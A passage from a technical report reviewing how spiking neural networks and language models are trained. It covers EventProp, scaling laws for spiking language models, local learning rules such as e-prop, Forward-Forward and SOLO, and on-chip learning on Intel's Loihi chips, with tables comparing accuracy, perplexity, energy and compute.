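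EventProp extends this idea to whole networks. *Event-Based Backpropagation can compute Exact Gradients for Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) introduced the algorithm and showed that it gives exact gradients even with hard thresholds. Between spikes, the potentials follow smooth equations. The backward pass solves a matching set of equations in reverse, and neurons exchange errors only at the times they fired, so the machine stores neuron states at spikes instead of at every time step.

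However, exact gradients can't correct a neuron that never fires if the error is measured on spike times. The neuron in the worked example never fired, so EventProp would have had no spike time to adjust, whereas the surrogate gradient fixed the neuron in one update.

In *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications*, Shoesmith, Knight and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise spoken words using EventProp on GPUs, then moved them to Loihi 2. The networks had a single hidden layer of 256, 512 or 1,024 neurons. The team compared EventProp with a fast implementation of backpropagation through time. When recordings were divided into more time steps, EventProp's memory use stayed almost constant, while that of backpropagation through time grew in proportion to the number of steps. EventProp was also faster beyond about 500 steps.

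Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits for Loihi 2 had no significant effect on accuracy. In tests of inference only, the chip used 0.50 millijoules per recording and took 2.6 milliseconds with 1,024 neurons. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for embedded devices, used 92 millijoules and took 27 milliseconds when it handled one recording at a time. In batches of 64 it used 15.5 millijoules per recording, which cut Loihi 2's energy advantage from about 180-fold to about 30-fold.

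### How spiking language models scale

Larger spiking language models such as SpikingBrain start from the weights of an ordinary model. Those trained from random weights are smaller, and some are only partly spiking. Liu's model, for example, passes ordinary numbers through the network and uses spikes as inputs to some calculations. A version with 194 million parameters, trained on four Nvidia A800 GPUs, had a perplexity of 8.90, about 8% higher than the 8.27 of an ordinary GPT-2 model of similar size. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better. The test text may overlap with the training data, which would make both scores less reliable.

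In *NeuronSpark*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.16 billion parameters that runs 12 time steps for every token. With fixed thresholds, the neurons tended either to fire at almost every token or to stop firing, and training failed. Making the threshold and the leak depend on the token kept training stable. This model also passes ordinary numbers, rather than spikes, between many of its parts.

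Neither project shows what happens as compute increases. Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, set out to measure that in October. They used RWKV, an architecture that replaces attention with a running summary of the text, and made its activations spike. They trained the models with an arctangent surrogate at four compute budgets: 3 × 10^17, 10^18, 3 × 10^18 and 10^19 operations. At each budget they trained four or five sizes, giving larger models less text, and fitted a curve to find the size with the lowest loss. The best size N grew with the compute C as:

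N ∝ C^0.56

Ten times the compute thus calls for a model 3.6 times larger and 2.8 times as much text. The 2022 Chinchilla study found an exponent of 0.5 for ordinary Transformers, so spiking barely changes how a developer should divide compute between model size and data. Even this small difference may come from how parameters are counted, since the exponent rises to 0.75 if N leaves out the parameters that handle the vocabulary.

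The team then trained a 2.44-billion-parameter model on 7.1 billion tokens, using about 10^20 operations. The trend predicted a loss of 2.74 nats, and the model reached 2.76. A difference of 0.1 nats changes perplexity by about 10%.

They also trained ordinary RWKV models and Transformers in the same way, which let them separate how much of the spiking model's disadvantage came from the RWKV architecture and how much from spiking. RWKV raised the loss by about 0.16 nats compared with a Transformer at every budget. Spiking added another 0.34 nats at the smallest budget and, as reported, 0.23 at the largest.

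At 10^19 operations, the spiking model's loss was 0.39 nats higher than the Transformer's, which made its perplexity nearly 50% higher. The check run used ten times as much compute and still had a higher loss than the 2.67 the Transformer reached at 10^19. By interpolation, the spiking models needed about 15 times as much compute to match the Transformer's loss at the smallest budget. A developer would need this extra compute on any hardware, so a neuromorphic machine would have to be much cheaper per operation to break even.

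### Whether the cost of spiking keeps falling

If the cost of spiking shrinks steadily with compute, it might become negligible at frontier scale. The reported figures suggest a steady fall, but the paper contains two sets of optimal losses for the spiking models, and they disagree at the two middle budgets. One set appears in the comparison with ordinary models, the other in the list of fitted optima. Subtracting the ordinary RWKV loss from each gives:

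| Budget | Ordinary RWKV loss | Spiking cost, from the comparison | Spiking cost, from the fitted optima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^17 | 3.363 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| 10^18 | 3.177 | 0.305 | 0.264 |
| 3 × 10^18 | 3.030 | 0.266 | 0.226 |
| 10^19 | 2.835 | 0.225 | 0.227 |

With the fitted optima, the cost falls quickly at first and is then flat between 3 × 10^18 and 10^19.

The individual runs listed in the paper support the fitted optima. The best runs at 10^18 and 3 × 10^18 had losses of 3.441 and 3.256, both within 0.001 of the fitted values. The comparison uses losses about 0.04 higher, a larger gap than the variation between repeated runs, which was at most 0.003. Using the best single run at 10^19 instead of the fitted value would lower the last figure to 0.216, so a slow decline is possible. But the steady fall depends on two numbers that look wrong, unless a similar error affects the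 ordinary models too.

The check run can't settle this, because it has no ordinary model at 10^20 to compare with. It is also a million times smaller than a frontier-scale run, and none of the other spiking language models here used more than about three times its compute:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu's smaller model | 194 million | 3 billion | 3.5 × 10^18 |
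| NeuronSpark | 1.16 billion | 2.1 billion | 1.5 × 10^19 for one time step, up to 1.8 × 10^20 for all 12 |
| Saunders and colleagues' check run | 2.44 billion | 7.1 billion | 10^20 |
| Liu's larger model | 874 million | 48.8 billion | 2.6 × 10^20 |

Extrapolating the trend that far gives odd results. At 10^26 operations, the formula from Saunders and colleagues gives about 5 trillion parameters and only 3 trillion tokens, a tenth of the text Microsoft used for a much smaller run. Another of their fits estimates that a spiking model's loss could never fall below about 2.7 nats, a level their Transformer had already beaten. They treat that fit as unreliable, and rightly, since it estimates five quantities from 19 runs.

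In the same study, the share of neurons firing rose as models were trained on more text per parameter, and levelled off at about 36%. An event-driven chip saves energy by skipping the work for silent neurons, but at that rate it would skip less than two thirds of the work, well short of the 90% assumed in Intel's Hala Point test.

### Whether a chip could run the backward pass

Surrogate gradients make it possible to train spiking models on GPUs, but they don't give neuromorphic chips the ability to train. The surrogate is used only in the backward pass, which needs stored histories, signed error values and weights that the hardware can read in reverse. The surrogate also removes much of the sparsity, because a neuron a full unit below its threshold still has a surrogate slope of 0.2 and so passes back an error even though it sent no spike. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks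 via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) concludes that the method is unsuitable for neuromorphic hardware. In their survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) make the broader point that such hardware suits event-driven computation but does not by itself provide a scalable way to work out which weights caused an error.

These may only be limits of present chips, since a designer could build one to run the backward pass. This has already happened on a small scale. *Direct Training High-Performance Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2024), a review, lists two accelerators designed for training spiking networks, H2Learn and SATA. Researchers have also run a form of backpropagation on Loihi. They have trained the yin-yang classifier with EventProp on SpiNNaker2, which makes it hard to argue that all neuromorphic hardware is unsuitable for training.

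*SpiNNaker2* (2024) describes a version of EventProp in which the chip computes weight updates with the Adam optimizer. Several copies of a layer can process different examples and pool their gradients, as in training on many GPUs. Scholze and colleagues consider EventProp easy to run on SpiNNaker2, because the chip's messages can carry error signals, but "hard or even impossible" to run on other neuromorphic systems with dedicated digital cores.

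So nothing in principle prevents neuromorphic hardware from training frontier models. But a chip for that purpose would also need the large memory, 32-bit records and fast links that GPUs already have, and each of these uses space and energy that neuromorphic designs try to save. It would keep an advantage only if training itself stayed sparse. Surrogate gradients don't keep training sparse, and training on whole numbers gives up sparsity by design. EventProp does keep it sparse, but the networks that Shoesmith's team and the SpiNNaker2 researchers trained with it had one hidden layer, and all the language models in the table used surrogates.

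## Learning rules that use only local information

Training with surrogate gradients still needs a backward pass through the whole network, the part of training that suits neuromorphic chips least. Local learning rules update each weight without an error signal passed back through the whole network. Researchers have used one to train language models of up to 2 billion parameters from random weights. But that rule still uses ordinary backpropagation within groups of 6 or 12 layers, and stricter rules have worked well only in much smaller networks.

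### Credit assignment

Working out how much each weight contributed to an error is called credit assignment. In symbols, backpropagation's two calculations for each layer are:

δ[l] = (W[l+1]ᵀ · δ[l+1]) ⊙ f′[l]

ΔW[l] = −η · δ[l] · h[l−1]ᵀ

Here δ[l] is the error signal for layer l, W[l+1] holds the weights from that layer to the next, and the raised T means the calculation applies them backward, from the next layer to layer l. The term f′[l] is the slope of each unit's response, h[l−1] is the layer's input, and η is the learning rate. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry.

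The second calculation is already local, because it multiplies a weight's input by the error of the neuron receiving that input. The first is harder to make local, because it needs the next layer's weights and can't start until every later layer has finished its forward and backward passes.

A core on a chip like Loihi 2 already has its neurons' incoming spikes, weights and state. A learning rule that used only these would need no reversed copy of the weights, no backward traffic and no long-term storage of activations. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that GPUs favour dense calculations in large batches and run sparse, asynchronous local updates inefficiently, so a local rule may look worse on a GPU than it would on suitable hardware.

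Local rules differ in how much information each update can use. A synapse-local rule uses the activity of the two neurons that a synapse connects, sometimes with one signal from outside. A layer-local rule uses an error calculated within a single layer. A block-local rule runs backpropagation through a group of layers but passes no error between groups.

### Synapse-local rules

The best-known synapse-local rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which neuroscientists observed in the brain. If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, the synapse gets stronger, and if it fires shortly after, the synapse gets weaker:

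Δw = A · exp(−Δt / τ) if the sender fired first

Δw = −A · exp(−Δt / τ) if the receiver fired first

Δt is the time between the two spikes, A sets the size of the change, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades. With A = 0.01 and τ = 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds moves the weight up or down by about 0.006. The rule can pick out inputs that tend to occur together, but it doesn't use any measure of the network's error, so it can't adjust a weight to reduce that error.

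Three-factor rules add a signal M that carries this information, such as a reward:

Δw_ji = η · M · e_ji

The eligibility trace e_ji is a fading record of recent activity at the synapse from neuron i to neuron j. If every synapse receives the same reward, each one's contribution can be estimated only from the weak correlation between its own activity and the reward. These estimates are very noisy, which limits what rules that rely on a shared reward can learn.

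Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, reduced this noise by sending each neuron its own signal. Their rule, e-prop, is:

ΔW_ji = −η · Σ_t L_j[t] · e_ji[t]

L_j[t] = Σ_k B_jk · (y_k[t] − y*_k[t])

The learning signal L_j is the sum of the network's output errors, each multiplied by a feedback weight B_jk. Each error is the difference between the actual output y_k and the correct output y*_k.

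The neuron from the earlier examples shows how this works. It received the inputs 1, 0 and 1 and should have fired at step 3. For a simple neuron, the trace is the surrogate slope multiplied by a running total of the input, which fades by λ = 0.8 at each step:

| Step | Input X | Fading total of the input | Surrogate slope | Trace | Learning signal | Contribution to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
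| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.610 | 0.610 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.480 | 0.384 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.64 + 1 = 1.64 | 0.999 | 1.638 | −1 | −1.638 |

Backpropagation through time gave the same gradient, −1.638, but it works backwards through a stored history, while e-prop works forwards and keeps one running total. The two agree exactly here because the neuron is itself the output. In a network with loops, e-prop leaves out the effect of one neuron's spike on the later spikes of others, so its gradient is only approximate.

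Bellec and colleagues tested e-prop on speech, training networks of 800 neurons to identify which of 61 speech sounds was in each 10-millisecond slice of a recording. They used 2,400 neurons to transcribe whole sentences. E-prop came close to backpropagation through time on both tasks, though it learned more slowly. It also learned to play two Atari games with a few hundred recurrent neurons. E-prop's memory and computing needs grow only with the number of synapses, which suits small chips. *SENECA* (2023) describes a digital neuromorphic processor that computes the traces during the forward pass.

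Depth is a bigger problem. In one task, a network had to count cues on its left and right and choose a side about a second later. E-prop solved it, but the version whose feedback weights copy the output weights failed when extra spiking layers were added between the recurrent network and the output. Backpropagation through time still succeeded. Each neuron also needs a feedback weight for every output, which is manageable for 61 speech sounds but an obstacle for language models with vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens.

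### Replacing parts of the backward pass

Other rules keep some form of feedback between layers but make it easier to build. Feedback alignment replaces the reversed weights W[l+1]ᵀ with a fixed random matrix, so the hardware no longer has to keep a second copy of the weights and update it at every step. The network can still learn because its forward weights gradually adapt to the random feedback. A direct version sends the output error straight to every layer, much as e-prop does with random feedback weights.

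Target propagation sends a target activity down to each layer instead of an error. Extra connections learn to approximately invert each layer, and the network uses them to compute the targets. Each layer then adjusts its own weights to bring its activity closer to its target.

Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, tested these methods on harder tasks than earlier studies had. Several variants came close to backpropagation on handwritten digits and on small photographs in ten classes. On ImageNet, backpropagation reached 28.6% accuracy, feedback alignment 6.9% and the best version of target propagation 1.7%. All three used a network that did not share weights between parts of the image. This is more realistic for a brain, but it reduced accuracy even for backpropagation.

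The team warned against concluding that the methods could never work on ImageNet, since better tuning or different architectures might help. It couldn't test direct feedback alignment on ImageNet because the feedback matrices did not fit in a GPU's 16 gigabytes of memory. Good results on small tasks were a poor guide to how a rule would scale.

Predictive coding takes a different approach. Each layer has an adjustable state h[l] and compares it with the prediction from the layer below:

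e[l] = h[l] − f(h[l−1]; W[l])

With the correct output supplied at the top, the network adjusts the states for K steps to reduce the total error. Each layer then updates its weights using its own e[l]. The update equals that of backpropagation if the states settle completely and some further conditions hold.

Settling takes longer in deep networks, because the influence of an output error moves down only one layer per step. A 2026 comparison shows the cost. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, the same kind of ten-class photograph task, using many different rules:

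| Rule | Accuracy with 3 layers | Accuracy with 9 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 79.3% | 86.1% |
| Predictive coding, 1 step | 66.2% | 52.4% |
| Predictive coding, 20 steps | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| Target propagation | 75.5% | 56.9% |
| Forward-Forward | 48.0% | 54.1% |
| Separate classifier for each layer | 82.5% | 82.7% |
| Deeper auxiliary network for each layer (AugLocal) | 80.7% | 86.7% |

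The separate classifiers beat backpropagation in the three-layer network but gained almost nothing from six more layers. AugLocal kept up with backpropagation, but it trains most layers through an extra network with several layers, so its updates are only loosely local.

### Forward-Forward and other layer-local rules

Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author of the ImageNet study, proposed the Forward-Forward algorithm in 2022. It replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. One pass uses a positive example, such as an image with its correct label, and the other a negative example, such as the same image with a wrong label. Each layer tries to make its "goodness" high for the first and low for the second. Goodness is usually the sum of the layer's squared activations:

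G = Σ_i h_i²

Loss = −log σ(G⁺ − θ) − log σ(θ − G⁻)

G⁺ and G⁻ are the goodness for the positive and negative examples, θ is a threshold, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a simple layer without normalization, the update on a positive example is:

Δw_ij = 2η · (1 − σ(G − θ)) · h_i · x_j

This is a three-factor rule whose factors are the weight's input x_j, its neuron's output h_i, and a single number for the whole layer. A neuromorphic chip could handle that easily, but one number per layer provides very little information about what each neuron should change.

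A layer can learn more from its own classifier. In layer-wise cross-entropy, each layer has an output head that predicts the right answer, and the layer learns from the head's error. For a language model, each head must score every token in the vocabulary. In the largest language model that Wu and colleagues trained, the 12 heads contain 463 million parameters, compared with 124 million in the model itself. The method avoids sending error signals backward between layers, but the extra parameters are a serious drawback on chips with little memory.

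### Why layer-local rules fall behind

Wu and colleagues give two explanations for Forward-Forward's poor results. The first is that all the layers change at once, so each layer's inputs keep shifting while it learns from them. The team proved that, under some assumptions, the average loss falls quickly to within a certain margin of its best value. In simple test networks with 2 to 16 layers, progress slowed at a level that depended on depth, though the proof doesn't show that the loss must stop falling once it is within the margin.

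The second explanation is that the layers' representations collapse. In deeper layers, different inputs produce increasingly similar activations, so their error signals push the weights in nearly the same direction. With backpropagation, two inputs with similar activations in a layer can still receive different corrections if their outputs need different changes. In a 12-layer image classifier, the error signals covered about 32 independent directions per layer under backpropagation and only about 2 under Forward-Forward.

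To test this, the team spread Forward-Forward's updates evenly over all available directions. Accuracy in a three-layer network rose from 47.4% to 57.7%, but backpropagation stayed at 79.0% with the same change. The collapse therefore seems to explain some, but not most, of the gap.

The language-model results are worse. The team trained five Transformers with backpropagation, with layer-wise cross-entropy, and with a contrastive version of Forward-Forward that compares the correct next token with a few random ones. The ratios in brackets compare each perplexity with backpropagation's:

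| Parameters | Layers | Backpropagation | Layer-wise cross-entropy | Contrastive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 2 | 138 | 166 (1.20) | 516 (3.73) |
| 16 million | 4 | 68 | 84 (1.22) | 313 (4.59) |
| 30 million | 6 | 48 | 64 (1.33) | 275 (5.74) |
| 51 million | 8 | 39 | 54 (1.38) | 256 (6.55) |
| 124 million | 12 | 28 | 42 (1.51) | 258 (9.19) |

The contrastive rule gained nothing from the last increase in size. Layer-wise cross-entropy kept improving, but more slowly than backpropagation. However, the larger models also have more layers, so the table doesn't show the effect of size separately from that of depth. The training data were also limited to 50 million distinct tokens, which the largest model saw about 50 times.

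Width may matter as much as depth. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-Wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, trained image networks one layer at a time, freezing each layer before starting the next so that the next layer's inputs stayed fixed. In a four-layer network 32 times wider than their standard one, this method was more accurate than backpropagation at the end of training, partly because the backpropagation run got worse late in training. With eight layers, the two methods finished with almost equal accuracy in the widest networks, but backpropagation's best score during training was still higher.

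This result is encouraging for strictly local learning rules, but making every layer 32 times wider multiplies the number of weights by about 1,000. The test was also a small image task, and large language models have dozens of layers.

Automated searches for better rules are at an even earlier stage. In *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026) searched for formulas that can use a layer's own values and those of the next layer. Their best-known test used a network of 784 weights to identify digits from a single row of pixels. The discovered rule reached 67% accuracy, compared with 71% for backpropagation and 63% when the first layer stayed at its random starting weights. Finding the rule also required backpropagation, through up to 500 training steps at a time.

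### SOLO and the shared readout

Block-local learning divides a network into K blocks. The forward pass is the same as usual, but no error crosses from one block to the one before it:

h_k = F_k(stop(h_k−1); θ_k)

Δθ_k = −η · ∂ℓ_k / ∂θ_k

F_k is the k-th block, and θ_k is its weights. "Stop" passes the activations forward but blocks the error from passing back. Each block except the last has an auxiliary head, a small extra network that predicts the next token and provides the local loss ℓ_k. The developer discards the heads after training.

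Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, used this approach to train language models of 340 million, 1.3 billion and 2 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. Their main change was to the readout, the matrix that turns a model's internal numbers into a score for each token. In earlier block-local methods, each head learned its own. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 2,048, one readout has 67 million parameters. In SOLO, every head instead uses a read-only copy of the final block's readout:

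z_k = τ_k · W̄ · φ_k(h_k)

Here, z_k are the scores, φ_k is the rest of the head, τ_k is a learned scaling factor, and W̄ is a copy of the final readout from one step earlier. Only the final block's loss changes the readout. The copy gives earlier blocks some information about what the end of the network has learned, without making them wait for an error signal about the current text. The copy can be 50 steps old with almost no loss of quality.

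Sharing one readout across blocks lowered perplexity by 0.4 to 0.6 compared with using separate readouts. This seems to be mainly because the blocks then all represent tokens in the same way. When the team gave each block a differently rotated version of the same readout, which contains the same information, a small model's perplexity rose by up to 13.

SOLO came much closer to backpropagation than the layer-local rules had:

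| Parameters | Backpropagation | SOLO, two blocks | SOLO, four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 28.04 | 29.05 (+3.6%) | 31.19 (+11.2%) |
| 1.3 billion | 21.61 | 22.29 (+3.1%) | 23.59 (+9.2%) |
| 2 billion | 20.93 | 21.57 (+3.1%) | 22.21 (+6.1%) |

Average accuracy on six standard tests stayed within one percentage point of backpropagation in every case.

The gap may have narrowed partly because the largest model's backpropagation baseline was weak and therefore easier to match. All three models were trained on the same 15 billion tokens, which is 44 per parameter for the smallest and only 7.5 for the largest. That was too little text to show what backpropagation could do at 2 billion parameters, and on one of the tests the 2-billion-parameter backpropagation model had a worse perplexity than the 1.3-billion-parameter one.

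### Why one gap widens and the other narrows

Wu and colleagues found that the gap grows with scale, while Yin and colleagues found that it shrinks. The results are compatible because the experiments scaled different things. In Wu's experiments, every layer learned separately, so the number of separately trained parts rose from 2 to 12 as the models grew. Yin's SOLO models all had 24 layers, split into two blocks of 12 or four blocks of 6, with ordinary backpropagation inside each block. The larger models were wider but had no more block boundaries for errors to cross.

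Another experiment by Wu and colleagues supports this reading. They divided a 12-layer image classifier into blocks of different sizes and trained each block with Forward-Forward's loss:

| Blocks | Layers per block | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 53.0% |
| 4 | 3 | 67.6% |
| 2 | 6 | 76.2% |
| 1 | 12 | 78.7% |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 12 | 85.7% |

Going from twelve blocks to two recovered most of the lost accuracy. Even a single block did not match ordinary backpropagation, so some of the gap comes from Forward-Forward's loss function rather than the boundaries between blocks. SOLO also avoids that loss function, since its heads learn ordinary next-token prediction.

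A study from October provides a further test. Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of roughly 125 million and 400 million parameters in two and four blocks. They gave each model 20 tokens per parameter, which makes the sizes easier to compare than SOLO's. They also tried three kinds of auxiliary head, each with its own readout. Converted from their reported losses, the increases in perplexity over backpropagation are:

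| Auxiliary head | Two blocks, 125M | Two blocks, 400M | Four blocks, 125M | Four blocks, 400M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feed-forward network | 4.7% | 4.2% | 14.1% | 11.9% |
| Transformer layer | 2.8% | 3.3% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Transformer layer, with the first block predicting two tokens ahead | 1.7% | 2.7% | 7.7% | 6.4% |

The number of blocks affects the gap far more than model size does. Doubling the blocks from two to four more than doubled the gap in every case. Larger models had a smaller gap with four blocks, but with two blocks the gap grew slightly with model size for two of the three heads. The 400-million-parameter model also has twice as many layers per block, which could account for some of the improvement. Each result comes from a single run, so the smallest differences may be noise.

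The study also found that later blocks added little. In the smaller model with four blocks, the first three layers and their head almost matched the loss of the whole network. Each block learned to predict the next token by itself and did little to prepare useful information for the blocks above. SOLO's later blocks added more. In its 1.3-billion-parameter model, perplexity fell from 28.2 after the first of four blocks to 23.6 after the last, although most of that improvement came from the second block.

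Both studies compare models trained on the same amount of text, which leaves out the extra compute the heads need. In the 400-million-parameter model with four blocks, the best heads added 48% to the training compute. Judging by how fast backpropagation's loss fell between the two model sizes, backpropagation could have matched the local model's loss with about 30% less compute than it used. By this rough estimate, four-block training needs about twice as much compute as backpropagation to reach the same loss. SOLO's heads add only 11 to 13% with two blocks, but the team didn't try eight blocks, partly because the heads would have added 89% at the smallest model size.

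### Whether a block is local enough for a neuromorphic chip

SOLO's blocks are local at the scale of a GPU cluster. Yin and colleagues trained the models on Nvidia A100s. In a separate test with eight GPUs, each holding one block, peak activation memory fell from 17.4 to 2.5 gigabytes. Slow connections also reduce training speed less, because errors no longer travel between GPUs. When the team limited the link between two GPUs to one gigabit a second, SOLO slowed by 1.2% and ordinary training by 51%.

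A neuromorphic core needs much stricter locality than SOLO provides. One of the four blocks in the 2-billion-parameter model has nearly 500 million weights, which would fill almost 30 Loihi 2 chips at 8 bits per weight. Training usually takes 16 bytes per parameter, which would raise the number to about 450 chips. SOLO shortens the backward pass, but errors would still have to travel back through the block's six layers and the head, so every one of those chips would have to take part.

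The local learning rules that best fit neuromorphic hardware have scaled worst, and at frontier scale even one layer is too large for a single chip. Microsoft AI's trillion-parameter model averages about 12 billion weights per layer. At 8 bits per weight, such a layer would take up two thirds of a Hala Point, and its training state would need about 11 of these machines. A layer-local rule would have to coordinate thousands of chips, although Forward-Forward would need to share only one number among them for each example.

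| Degree of locality | Largest example | Training compute | Compared with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse-local | E-prop: 2,400 spiking neurons, speech recognition | — | Close, but slower to learn |
| Layer-local | Wu and colleagues: language model with 124 million parameters | About 2 × 10^18, without the heads | Perplexity 1.5 times as high with cross-entropy, 9.2 times with the contrastive rule |
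| Block-local | SOLO: language model with 2 billion parameters | About 1.8 × 10^20, without the heads | Perplexity 3% higher with two blocks, 6% with four |

SOLO's largest run used about as much compute as the largest spiking language models, and over 500,000 times less than a frontier-scale run. All the language models in the table were trained on GPUs, and none used spikes. Al Mubasher and Awad's survey, which appeared shortly before SOLO, found that the largest demonstrated models all relied on backpropagation or close relatives of it. SOLO fits that pattern because much of its success comes from the backpropagation inside its blocks.

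## What has been trained on neuromorphic chips themselves

SOLO and the other locally trained language models were all trained on GPUs. The networks trained on neuromorphic chips have been tiny. The largest described below have between 300,000 and 400,000 weights and recognise clothing or everyday objects in pictures.

### Four meanings of on-chip learning

Four quite different tasks count as on-chip learning. The easiest is to store a new example. The chip copies the example into unused weights and compares later inputs with it, so no existing weight has to change.

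A chip can also train only the last layer of a network. Earlier layers, trained elsewhere, turn each input into a list of features, and the chip learns to classify those features. The error at the output applies directly to the weights being changed, so it doesn't have to be sent back through the earlier layers.

Fine-tuning a whole network changes every layer, so it needs some form of credit assignment, but it starts from weights that already work. Training from random weights lacks that starting point, and it's the only one of the four that resembles pretraining a language model.

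### Loihi's learning engine

In each core of Intel's Loihi chips, a circuit called the learning engine applies the programmable rule that changes the weights. The rule is a sum of products:

Δw = Σ_k c_k · V_k1 · V_k2 · …

The c_k are constants, and the V's are numbers available at the synapse, such as the weight and traces of the two neurons' recent activity. On the first Loihi, from 2018, weights had 1 to 9 bits, according to *Neuromorphic artificial intelligence systems*. A trace on that chip was a fading record of spikes. Loihi 2 can overwrite a trace with a number carried by a spike, and a neuron's program can write its own traces.

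The engine can't use the other weights of the same neuron. Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2026) had to work around this limit in *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, where they built a system that learns to recognise objects in video. The system represents each category by one or more prototypes, each a list of 1,280 features stored as one neuron's weights. To compare an input x with a prototype w, the neuron calculates y = Σ_j w_j · x_j, which measures similarity fairly only if both vectors have a Euclidean length of 1.

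Moving a prototype towards a new example changes its length. The usual remedy is to divide every weight by the new length, but that requires all the weights at once. The team replaced the division with a term that each synapse can calculate for itself:

Δw_j = α · (r · x_j − |r| · y · w_j)

Here α is the learning rate, and r is +1 after a correct prediction and −1 after a wrong one. If w = (1, 0), x = (0.6, 0.8), α = 0.1 and r = 1, then y is 0.6, the first weight doesn't change and the second rises by 0.08. The new prototype, (1, 0.08), has a length of 1.003. Exact division would have given (0.997, 0.075), which is nearly the same.

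The full rule has run only in simulation. Software limitations let the chip apply it only once per prototype, when the weights are still zero and the learning rate is 1. The formula then reduces to Δw_j = x_j, so the chip copies the example into the weights. If a prototype later gives a wrong answer, the chip stores another prototype instead of correcting the first, and so needs about twice as many as the full rule would.

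With 25 rounds of video clips covering 40 categories, the system reached 90.0% accuracy. The non-spiking version of the algorithm reached 93.0%, and the best competing method 96.2%. On Loihi 2, each prediction and update took 0.33 milliseconds and used 0.05 millijoules. Running the non-spiking version on the GPU of a Jetson Orin Nano took 4.2 times as long and used 183 times as much energy.

These figures leave out the pretrained image model, which runs on a GPU and extracts the features. On the Jetson, even an 8-bit version of that model accounts for about 85% of the energy used above idle. Moving the learning step to Loihi 2 could therefore save at most about 15% of that energy.

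In a test of sparse updates on Loihi 2, only one prototype learned from each example, but the chip's learning engine still read all 384,000 synapses, so updating one prototype took as long as updating all of them. For training in general, this means sparse error signals would save little time on Loihi 2 unless Intel changed the engine to skip synapses whose receiving neuron has nothing to learn. Running the learning phase once per example, instead of at each of 20 time steps, did make the whole cycle 5.6 times faster.

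### Backpropagation on Loihi

A simple multiplication rule can carry out backpropagation if the sending neuron's activity and the receiving neuron's error reach each synapse at the same moment. Shrestha, Fang and colleagues (2021) used an approximate version of backpropagation to train multilayer networks on the first Loihi, and tested them on four image tasks (*In-Hardware Learning of Multilayer Spiking Neural Networks on a Neuromorphic Processor*). Renner, Sheldon and colleagues, a team led by Los Alamos National Laboratory, later came closer to the standard algorithm. *The backpropagation algorithm implemented on spiking neuromorphic hardware* describes their network, which has 400 inputs, 400 hidden neurons, 10 outputs and 164,000 weights.

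A spiking neuron has only one output, which has to carry its activity at one moment and its error at another. The team therefore divided the work on each image into 12 time steps. A single spike travels around a ring of 12 extra neurons and switches on the layers that should be active at each step:

| Time steps | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Spikes pass through the input, hidden and output layers |
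| 4 | Extra neurons compare the output with the correct answer |
| 5 and 7 | Weights that should be larger increase, first those into the output layer and then those into the hidden layer |
| 9 and 11 | Weights that should be smaller decrease, in the same order |

The increases and decreases need separate rounds because a spike can't be negative. The learning rule is:

Δw = (2r − 1) · 2 · x · y

Here x is 1 if the sending neuron fires, y is 1 if the receiving neuron fires, and r is a signal shared by the whole chip that equals 1 in steps 5 and 7 and 0 otherwise. Suppose an image of a 7 makes the output neuron for the digit 1 fire. In step 5, the neuron for 7 receives an error spike, and its weights from all active hidden neurons rise by 2. In step 9, the neuron for 1 receives an error spike, and its weights from the same hidden neurons fall by 2.

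Loihi stores these weights as even integers from −256 to 254, so every change is the smallest step the chip can record, whatever the size of the error. On the scale of the original network, that step is about 0.002, which is 2,000 times the learning rate of one millionth used in the last phase of Microsoft's trillion-parameter run.

The design also has to duplicate the output weights across five sets of synapses, which all receive the same updates. One set is for the output layer, two are for extra layers that decide whether a neuron is in the range where it should learn, and two send positive and negative errors back to the hidden layer.

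The network averaged 95.7% accuracy on MNIST, the standard test of handwritten-digit recognition, after 60 passes through the data. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *AI algorithms deployed on-chip reduce power consumption of deep learning applications* (2024) gives "above 96%", which matches the best run but not the average. A version with 784 inputs and about 318,000 weights reached 79% on Fashion-MNIST, a harder test with pictures of clothing, compared with 84.4% for an ordinary network of the same size.

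Learning used most of the energy. Each training image took 1.5 milliseconds and 0.6 millijoules, and almost all of that energy went to activity in the circuit rather than idle power. A smaller circuit that could only run the trained network used 0.0025 millijoules per image, about 240 times less. By comparison, a language model on GPUs needs about three times as many operations for a training token as for an inference token.

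According to the laboratory, Loihi matched the speed of conventional hardware at 2.5% of the power. The paper reports a roughly 100-fold power saving over a GPU, but only for small batches. GPUs waste the most energy when batches are small, and large training runs don't have to use small batches.

A rough calculation shows how much batch size matters. At six operations per weight, each image takes about a million operations, so Loihi performs 1.6 billion operations per joule. Microsoft's GPUs, running at 20% of their 16-bit peak, performed about 260 billion per joule, roughly 160 times as many, based on the rack power used earlier. Part of the gap is due to Loihi being an old research chip.

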